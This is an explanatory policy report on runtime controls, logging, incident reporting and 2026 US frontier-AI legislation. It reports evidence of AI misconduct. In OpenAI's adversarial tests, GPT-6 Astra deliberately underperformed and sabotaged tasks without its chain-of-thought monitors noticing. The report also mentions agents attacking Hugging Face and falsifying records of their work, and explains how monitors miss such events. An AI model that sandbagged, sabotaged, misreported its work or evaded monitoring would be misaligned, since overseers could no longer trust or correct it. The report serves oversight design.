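*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) starts from the management standards that many companies already follow, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US standards agency NIST. A company can satisfy these standards, or the rules on safety frameworks in California's SB 53, while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls.

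Koch, an independent researcher, proposes five steps:

1. Extract the objective from the standard, law or company policy.
2. Rewrite it as a specific control with seven parts.
3. Judge whether software can enforce it while the agent is running.
4. Assign it to one or more layers: written policy, the design of the system, runtime control, or later checks such as audits.
5. Name the evidence that the control will produce and the person who answers for it.

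If a developer promises that its internal agents will not send files outside the company without an employee's approval, the rewriting step might produce the following control.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Any agent doing internal research |
| Action | Sending a file |
| Protected resource or outside effect | Company data leaving the network |
| Condition | An employee has approved this file and this recipient |
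| Decision | Send if approved; otherwise hold the file and ask |
| Evidence | Signed record of the request, the approver and the time |
| Owner | Head of security |

Writing the promise out this way shows what the published sentence leaves unclear, such as whether one approval covers later versions of the same file. It also gives an auditor something specific to ask for.

Koch's rubric for the third step has six criteria. A rule suits runtime enforcement if the harm must be prevented before the action happens, the software can observe the relevant facts in time, and the rule is precise and requires little social or ethical judgement to apply. It also helps if mistakes are hard to undo, which makes intervention urgent, and if the log will clearly show what the control did.

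The promise about files passes because nobody can recall data once an outsider has it, and the software can check the recipient and the approval before it sends anything. Compliance is a yes-or-no question, and the employee makes any difficult judgement. Koch gives a similar rating to a rule that a purchasing agent needs human approval to spend more than €5,000.

Runtime controls can only partly enforce a company's promise that it can attribute and reconstruct every action of its internal agents. Software can write the log as the agent works and stop the agent if the log is unavailable, but people can only find out whether the log is good enough to reconstruct an incident by trying to do so. Koch rates a comparable requirement "medium to high" and divides it between runtime logging and later review.

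A promise to keep the catastrophic risk from internal agents "acceptable" is a poor candidate for a runtime control, because no single action reveals the risk, the evidence accumulates over months, and informed people disagree about what is acceptable. Koch's own example of a poor candidate is a requirement that an agent rank suppliers in a fair, explainable and contestable way. He would handle that requirement through the design of the ranking, regular audits, and human review of exceptions. For catastrophic risk, the equivalents are a risk report and an outside review.

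Many of the most important promises in safety frameworks are of this last kind, which limits how much of a framework runtime controls can enforce. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb, which a company might do to get a promise its software can check. A rule such as "no more than ten blocked actions a day" would be easy to enforce but would reveal almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

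Runtime controls also work better when the system's design already limits what an agent can do. For example, an agent that cannot send files does not need a rule requiring approval before it sends them. Koch proposes this method for design reviews but has not tested it, so it is unknown whether two reviewers would give the same promise the same score.

### Rules that take account of earlier steps

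An agent can break a policy without taking any action that is forbidden on its own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a company database and later emails an outside address. Each action is allowed, but together they may leak data. A rule that checks one action at a time has to either forbid one of them, which blocks useful work, or allow both and risk the leak.

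Kaptein and colleagues therefore apply each policy to the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far on a task. At each step, the agent calls a language model, uses a tool such as a database, or delegates work to another agent. The path records each step's type, input and output.

Before the agent takes its next step, the software calculates a score for each policy:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

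Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s is the proposed step, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The score is meant to be the probability that the step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a simple version that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email customer data", does not count as one, because it makes a violation less likely but cannot stop it.

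To guard against leaks, Kaptein and colleagues give each data source a sensitivity level. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, the score is the highest level it has accessed during the task, divided by the top of the scale. On an illustrative scale of 0 to 5, an agent that has read only public web pages (level 0) scores 0, and its email goes out. An agent that has read customer records at level 4 scores 4/5, or 0.8, even if it tries to send the same email. Depending on the company's thresholds, the software might then pause the agent, ask a person for approval, or end the task.

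Some violations involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions. An AI developer could face the same problem if one agent wrote the questions for a safety test while another prepared training data for the model being tested. Only the shared record, Σ, would show that information had passed between them.

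The software combines the scores of all the policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The combined score is the probability that the step violates at least one policy, if the violations are independent. If 20 policies each give a harmless step a score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the software may block a step that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy without enforcement to check what it would have blocked.

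They also require that the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor can then repeat the calculation and confirm that the control worked as the company claims, if the log includes the inputs and the version of each policy. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) are less strict in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. They use fixed rules for clear cases, such as an agent trying to read a file of passwords, and let a language model help to assess ambiguous ones, such as a command that might delete important files. A model can recognise dangers that no one wrote a rule for, but it may assess the same action differently on another day. A company that uses a model in this way should log the model's version, input and output.

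Software can prevent a violation only if it checks each step in advance. OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex checked afterwards, so it could only detect violations.

The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind. The product's scores are ratings of severity, so the 0.8 in the example means "serious" rather than a measured probability of four in five. Turning the scores into probabilities would take a large collection of real execution paths in which people had marked the violations, and no large enough collection exists. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan around the controls, which they considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile.

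### Traccia: from logs to evidence

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that turns logs of raw computer events into evidence about particular legal duties. Lawyers and officials can do little with the raw logs themselves. The platform builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, so a company can send the same records to other tools that use the standard.

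The worked example is an assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan, which the EU's AI Act treats as a high-risk use. When the assistant starts, the company registers it and declares its risk level. Before a request reaches the language model, one check blocks attempts to manipulate the model and another replaces personal details, such as email addresses, with placeholders. Traccia then records the model's version, the time it took, and the amount of text it processed. It links each record to the relevant article of the Act, such as Article 12 on logging or Article 14 on human oversight.

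Staff review a queue of flagged cases, and the platform stores each decision with the reviewer's name and comments. It treats a detected attack or a missing safety check as an incident and tracks it until someone resolves it. The company can export the policies, logs, reviews and incidents as a single file for an auditor.

Traccia also calculates a short code, called a hash, from the inputs and outputs. The code changes if anyone alters the text, so it can reveal later tampering, but not whether the record was originally complete or accurate. A company that stores both the record and the hash could replace both, so an outsider can rely on the hash more if an independent party received a copy of it at the time.

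Naik and colleagues report no measurements, such as the share of violations Traccia detects, the number of false alarms, or how much it slows an agent down. Apart from the loan example, their only evidence is a comparison with eight other platforms, in which they score their own product. Most of the authors work at the company Algen.AI. They write that Traccia mainly observes and alerts, and that in future they will explore more ways to block an agent's actions.

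A frontier developer could not use the platform's legal links as they stand, because they cover the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as lending but not the duties for the most capable models or the American state laws. The general approach would still help a careful company keep the file of evidence it needs for each promise in its framework.

### From a flag to an incident report

The three state laws require a developer to report any case outside a test in which a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Software cannot apply that definition directly, so a company has to find an observable sign of such behaviour, record enough to investigate it, and decide who judges whether the rest of the definition is met. One possible procedure is below.

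| Stage | What the company does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Chooses a sign that software can detect: an agent's report of its work contradicts the system's own log, outside a registered test | The definition, its version and a register of tests |
| Logging | Records each run independently of the agent | Model version, task, permissions, and every action with its time, input and result |
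| Detection | Compares the agent's report with the log and flags contradictions | The flag, its time and the version of the detector |
| Human triage | Looks for harmless causes, such as a software fault, and assesses the risk | Who reviewed the flag, when, what they concluded and why |
| Legal clock | A named officer decides when the company knew enough to have to report | The time, and the facts available at that point |
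| Report | Sends the required information to each authority | The report and any later corrections |

The log fields follow the minimum that Cheng and colleagues propose, which covers changes in an agent's state, its actions, decisions to escalate, and human interventions. They would also record an agent's objectives, permissions and policies at the start. Without these, an investigator could see what an agent did but not whether it was allowed to do it.

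In Koch's terms, different parts of the legal definition belong to different layers. Software can detect a contradiction between two records, but people have to decide whether the contradiction amounts to deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The main practical difficulty is that true events are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents complete 10 million runs a day and 10 of them contain a true event. If the detector catches 90% of true events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs, it flags 9 true events and about 10,000 harmless runs, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, a day's flags would take about 830 hours to review, which would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

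A second review stage makes the work manageable. For example, a slower automated check might examine every flag and keep 90% of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones.

| | True events flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are true | Human review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | about 830 hours |
| With a second stage | about 8 | about 100 | 1 in 13 | about 9 hours |

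The drawback is that the company now misses about two true events a day instead of one, or roughly 700 a year. The calculation also assumes that the second stage keeps 90% of the true events that reach it. That is less likely for unusual events if the second stage relies on the same information as the detector.

A detection rate of 90% may be optimistic. Koch cites WebGuard, a study in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. At 60%, the detector would flag only 6 of the 10 events, and about 5 would remain after the second stage. A company that publishes how many incidents it found should also publish an estimate of how many its detectors miss. Otherwise, readers may think a low count means the model is safe when the detector is just weak.

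The legal deadline depends on what the company knew and when. In the earlier example of a company in three states, engineers discovered a model's falsified records on a Monday morning, so the 72-hour deadline fell on Thursday morning. Now suppose the detector flagged the run late Friday night. An analyst opened the flag at 10 a.m. on Saturday, saw that the records contradicted each other and that no test was registered, and left the case for Monday.

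The Friday flag alone was probably too weak to give the company the reasonable belief that triggers New York's deadline, because most flags are false even after the second stage. But an official could argue that the analyst knew enough on Saturday, which would move the deadline to 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The company's answer would depend on whether anyone had assessed the catastrophic risk by then, which the triage record should show.

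If a deadline depends on what a company knows, the company has a reason to leave flags unread. A developer could remove that reason by promising in its safety framework to review, within, say, 24 hours, every flag that passes the second stage. The states could then penalise it for leaving those flags unreviewed, even if nobody could prove what it knew.

When the company decides to report, it already has most of the information that the states require. The log contains the date and shows whether the incident involved internal use, and the reviewer's notes contain the reasons the event qualifies. The company then only has to add a short description.

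### What the records cost

The logs contain the sensitive information that the controls are supposed to protect. A log of an agent's work in a hospital could include medical records, and a log from an AI developer could include details of an unreleased model. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. One would list the policies that ran and the resulting decisions, and auditors would have broad access to it. The other would hold the content of each step, and only people investigating an incident could open it. Removing personal details before storage, as Traccia does, protects people better but may also remove information an investigator needs, such as the address an agent sent a file to.

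The logs would also need a lot of storage. If each of the 10 million daily runs left one megabyte of text, the company would collect 10 terabytes a day, or more than 3,600 terabytes a year. It could save space by keeping full records only of flagged runs, but then it would delete the evidence of every event the detector had missed, which an investigator would want if the damage came to light months later. Traccia deletes raw logs on a schedule set by the customer's billing plan, though it keeps the reviews and incident records. A company with reporting duties should instead base the retention period on how long an incident might go unnoticed.

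Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and monitors all customer use in which the model operates tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One said that developers usually think about transparency only when something goes wrong, and then need a log of which information each agent fetched, which tool it picked, and why. Another described a catch-22 in which customers need transparency to trust such a system in the long run but first want proof that it works, so builders may put off adding transparency. The sample is small and comes from one employer,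 but putting off logging is a serious problem for incident reporting because a company cannot log a run after it has ended.

The developers interviewed needed a record of every detail to find a fault, while the users needed a summary they could understand. A summary written for users may leave out what an auditor has to check, so something like Claude Code's to-do list could not replace an execution log.

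### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can be the most informative part of a log. If an agent deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood an instruction or meant to hide something. Developers therefore use monitors, often other AI models, to check the reasoning for signs of misconduct.

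This evidence became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested it in normal conditions and in adversarial ones, in which it gave the model an incentive to avoid detection.

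In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says that the findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

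In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, which it may be. But if the flags came partly from reading the models' reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would also receive fewer flags. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would need to compare the models using evidence that does not depend on what they write, such as the files they changed and the permissions they used.

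Astra's design includes a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

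OpenAI still aims to preserve readable reasoning, but concluded from the results that it also needs auditing methods that do not depend on readable reasoning. It describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind the model's own alignment, and expanded it after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The safest course is for a company to record the model's written reasoning as output, not as proof of why the model acted. Controls such as the approval rule for files do not depend on that reasoning, because they check the action and the approval. A log of tool use does not depend on it either, if the log is kept by a system the agent cannot change.

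Incident reporting is harder to protect. The company's reviewers can use a log of actions to establish that an agent's report was false, but the states' definition requires deceptive techniques, and a false report can also be a mistake. When the agent's written reasoning reveals little, the reviewers have less evidence to distinguish deception from error, and so does any official who later questions their decision not to report.

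## The 2026 proposals that go beyond transparency

Developers decide which runtime controls to use and which logs to keep. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, none of the three state laws requires developers to show these controls or logs to an outside examiner. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law that would provide for outside examiners. The two companies disagree mainly about what should happen when an examiner finds a model too dangerous.

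### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. The first part sets out duties for developers, and the second proposes public investment in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

The duties apply to a company that develops models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Exceeding either financial figure is enough, which the July 2025 outline left ambiguous. A company with large research spending but few customers, which the three states exempt from publishing a framework, would have full duties. A capable developer below both figures would still be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and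 possibly Meta as the companies above the thresholds.

The computation threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the same as the EU's. Anthropic expects training a dangerous model may take less computation over time, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria every year.

| | July 2025 outline | June 2026 framework |
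|---|---|---|
| **Financial threshold** | Suggested figures of $100m revenue or $1bn spending | $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI research spending |
| **Computation threshold** | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| **Risks** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful autonomy | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research and development |
| **Public documents** | Framework, system card | Framework, system card, risk report every six months, evaluator's review |
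| **Certification** | Public, at each release | To a government agency, every year |
| **Incident reports** | None | Within 15 days |
| **Retaliation against staff** | Company describes its protections | Prohibited |
| **Penalties** | Amount left open; 30 days to correct a violation | Scale with global revenue and rise with repeated violations |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | Several options |

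Automated research is on the list because it could speed up or worsen the other three dangers. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer among the named priorities, though Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's definition, which includes them.

The newer text is looser in places. A company would only have to note the nature of each redaction, whereas the July text required it to justify each one. Safety frameworks would no longer have to cover keeping old versions. A company could still weaken its framework before a release, since the framework would only have to describe the process for changing it. But a company would have to publish a system card if it generally released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar capability. If it had cut its filter rate from 95% to 75%, readers could at least compare the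 two cards.

The system card rule covers only models for "general access". A company that offered a powerful model to a few dozen selected customers would not need a system card for it, but its next risk report would have to cover the model.

Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident improves on California's in one respect, by counting the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers. The 15-day reporting limit is also five times as long as the limits in New York and Illinois.

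### Testing a risk report

Every six months, a developer would publish a report on what its models can do in each risk category, how someone could cause harm with those abilities, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The report would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the models customers can use.

Anthropic's test for the public version is that a reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. A company could therefore fail the test even if everything it published were true, for example by redacting a result that would have alarmed readers.

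Anthropic does not explain how to apply this test, but the evaluators it proposes would have both versions of the report. An evaluator could split its staff into two teams. One would read only public material, then estimate each risk and record the evidence that mattered most. The other would do the same with the unredacted report, access to the models and the developer's answers to questions. Suppose the first team put the chance of a biological catastrophe over the next six months at 1 in 10,000 and the second put it at 1 in 500. The public report would have understated the danger by a factor of 20, even if both teams would call the risk "very low".

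Matching estimates would be weaker evidence that the report was sound, because both teams might trust the same flawed test. The evaluator would therefore also have to compare their reasons. The second team also wouldn't have everything the developer knows, so if no one mentioned a worrying result in the report or in an answer, neither team would find it.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as public information. When METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it relied largely on evidence from outside the report, such as months of public use of the model. If such evidence counts, a report could pass the test without containing enough evidence to support its conclusion.

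### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would publish a review of the latest risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with any key claim. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish its concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review. This would end the arrangement under which Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in 2026.

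Anthropic then offers legislators a menu. In one option, an agency looks for four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

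The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. To prevent the agency from abusing these powers, legislators could make it go to court for these remedies, require equal treatment of equally capable models, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

The last safeguard would rely heavily on the evaluator, because an official with good reason to disagree could do nothing if the developer and the evaluator both called a model safe. The fourth violation also gives developers a reason not to be candid, since admitting significant risk in their own reports could lead to a ban. Anthropic promises such admissions in its voluntary policy.

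None of the options requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Risk reports appear every six months, so customers might use a dangerous model for some time before an evaluator published its review. That delay would make it harder for the agency to prevent the first harm than to stop the next model.

### OpenAI's requests, June to September

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, is a blueprint for a federal law. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the duties that the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, add annual audits for large developers, and then override state laws on the same risks.

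The main addition is a bigger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

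The blueprint pays particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of AI. Developers would share measurements of their progress towards it with CAISI, and CAISI-certified outside assessors would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful internal deployments, because these can begin before a model is tested for public release.

Suppose CAISI found that a new model could plan an attack on a power grid and that its filters were easy to bypass. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model the next day, as long as it disclosed the finding and its response. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's plan, if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could in an extreme case restrict the released model without first going to court.

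In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to have to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. It also wanted them to send prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their model had circumvented, if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential data. This notice requirement would cover a break-in that injured nobody, which SB 53 may not cover.

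In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would depend on models' capabilities and apply only to a handful of well-funded developers. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but did not ask for an agency with the power to enforce this.

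OpenAI said it would support state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

### Prerequisites that do not exist yet

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, annotated OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that the blueprint's duties must be introduced in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. Neither recursive self-improvement nor loss of control has an accepted measure, and few organisations are qualified to assess frontier models. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measures and certify the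 assessors later.

Congress could override state law in one vote, but building the federal system would take years. If Congress overrode state law first, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and no working federal system would have replaced it. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal evaluations had begun.

Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a federal regime at least as strong as its own proposal. This is a safer position, but a strong statute would meet that condition as soon as it was enacted, so it could override state laws before there were enough evaluators to carry it out.

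The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation and whistleblowing duties depend on the term. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law. Anthropic largely avoids this problem by using California's definitions.

Khan's most serious objection is that a model would go through automatically if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff, so the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. She suggests a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main constraint to be experts' pay rather than computing power.

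She thinks the transparency duties would be the easiest to introduce, because Congress could start from existing documents and laws. But developers would still decide what to redact, and the annual audit would not check whether the redactions were justified. Khan would have companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, as signatories of the EU Code already do.

### Who would do the evaluating

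A rough calculation shows the size of the shortage. Five developers publishing two risk reports a year, each covering four risks, would produce 40 risk assessments. METR took about two months to review Anthropic's assessment of one such risk. At that pace, reviewing all 40 would occupy about seven teams for a full year, not counting any testing of newly released models. Reviewers would probably get faster with practice, but the work also requires very different kinds of expertise, since someone who can judge a virology test may know little about securing model weights.

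Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer hires the auditor that judges it. Khan objects that this gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his colleagues were weighing the same conflict of interest.

Anthropic proposes to address the conflict of interest with public funding or a common industry fund, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before evaluators could work for a developer. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign the highest-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

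Khan questions whether the evaluators need to be private. The US government accredits private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess their models directly. This might be quicker to set up and would make it easier to use classified information about weapons. The government would still have to recruit people from the companies it assesses, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic also considers a government evaluator ideal and thinks it could eventually replace the private ones.

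At the December panel that Keith reported, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that legislators must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standard. This is a fair objection to audits of how safe a model is, but a weaker one to audits like those in Illinois, which mainly check whether a company did what it promised.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

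When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the costs could form a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs a year earlier, when it warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

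The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that well-funded frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's September list. A smaller rival would have to build a department to do the same. The article also reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigns against state AI rules. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his backing gives critics a reason to doubt how broadly the company supports regulation.

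Lehane replied that the duties would not apply to start-ups or to researchers far from the frontier. Khan anticipated this answer and considers it incomplete, because the costs would act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up becomes a frontier developer. The size of those costs depends on the threshold and on who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither.

Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate the burden on companies of different sizes. If evaluations, reports and security tests cost $20 million a year, they would take up 2% of the research budget of a newcomer spending $1 billion, and 0.1% for a rival spending $20 billion. The newcomer would be at a disadvantage, but a small one compared with the cost of training its models. Continuous monitoring could change this estimate. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

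CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, partly from data they supply, which would give those companies a less visible advantage that may matter more. In Khan's view, whoever defines the measure of recursive self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous, and can influence the rules long after Congress has voted. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say.

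### The case against mandates

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, considered OpenAI's blueprint reasonable because a civilian agency would do the testing and keep most of it unclassified. He argued that this would keep testing from turning into licensing, in which a company needs official approval to release a model. He saw a greater risk of licensing in an early June executive order, which set up voluntary testing but made the process classified.

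In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ball's argument and doubts that CAISI's lack of power to block a model matters as much as it seems. He expects that if a test result were alarming enough, security officials would step in whatever the statute said, and the major developers would cooperate. Someone who fears arbitrary government power might therefore prefer Anthropic's version, in which the law lists the grounds for action and a court can review them.

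Mowshowitz generally welcomed the blueprint, but he feared the government might enforce a federal law selectively or not at all, and that compromises in Congress would weaken duties he already considered mild. He also wanted far more than million-dollar fines, because the law has to be able to force a company to comply. The court proceedings and equal-treatment rule that Anthropic proposes would help against selective enforcement, but not if an agency never brought a case.

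The industry's main argument is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Around $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is weak evidence of the cost of testing a handful of companies' most powerful models.

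### Who may overrule the states

Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

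On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the Colorado act, but the state replaced it with a lighter, notice-based law before any court had ruled.

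Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate majority leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate.

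In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who called three years "a lifetime in AI" at the December panel, was one of 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against the draft.

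Anthropic and OpenAI would both accept preemption on conditions, but OpenAI's version is broader. OpenAI would override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects that phrase to cause years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Anthropic would let Congress override state law only for specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and would have courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under other state laws. But a federal law with Anthropic's 15-day limit could override the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois.

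### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties would increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Licensed private organisations would continually assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. Illinois's audits do not assess whether a framework is adequate.

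The secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that this power extends to development and internal use, whereas Anthropic's options concern only deployed models. The secretary also would not have to wait for an outside evaluator's finding. The company could demand a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), compared with a maximum of $3 million per repeated violation in New York.

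As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Illinois could then keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if Congress chose 15 days. The comparison would be harder for a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, and someone would have to decide whether it counted as more protective.

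The revision followed the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement.

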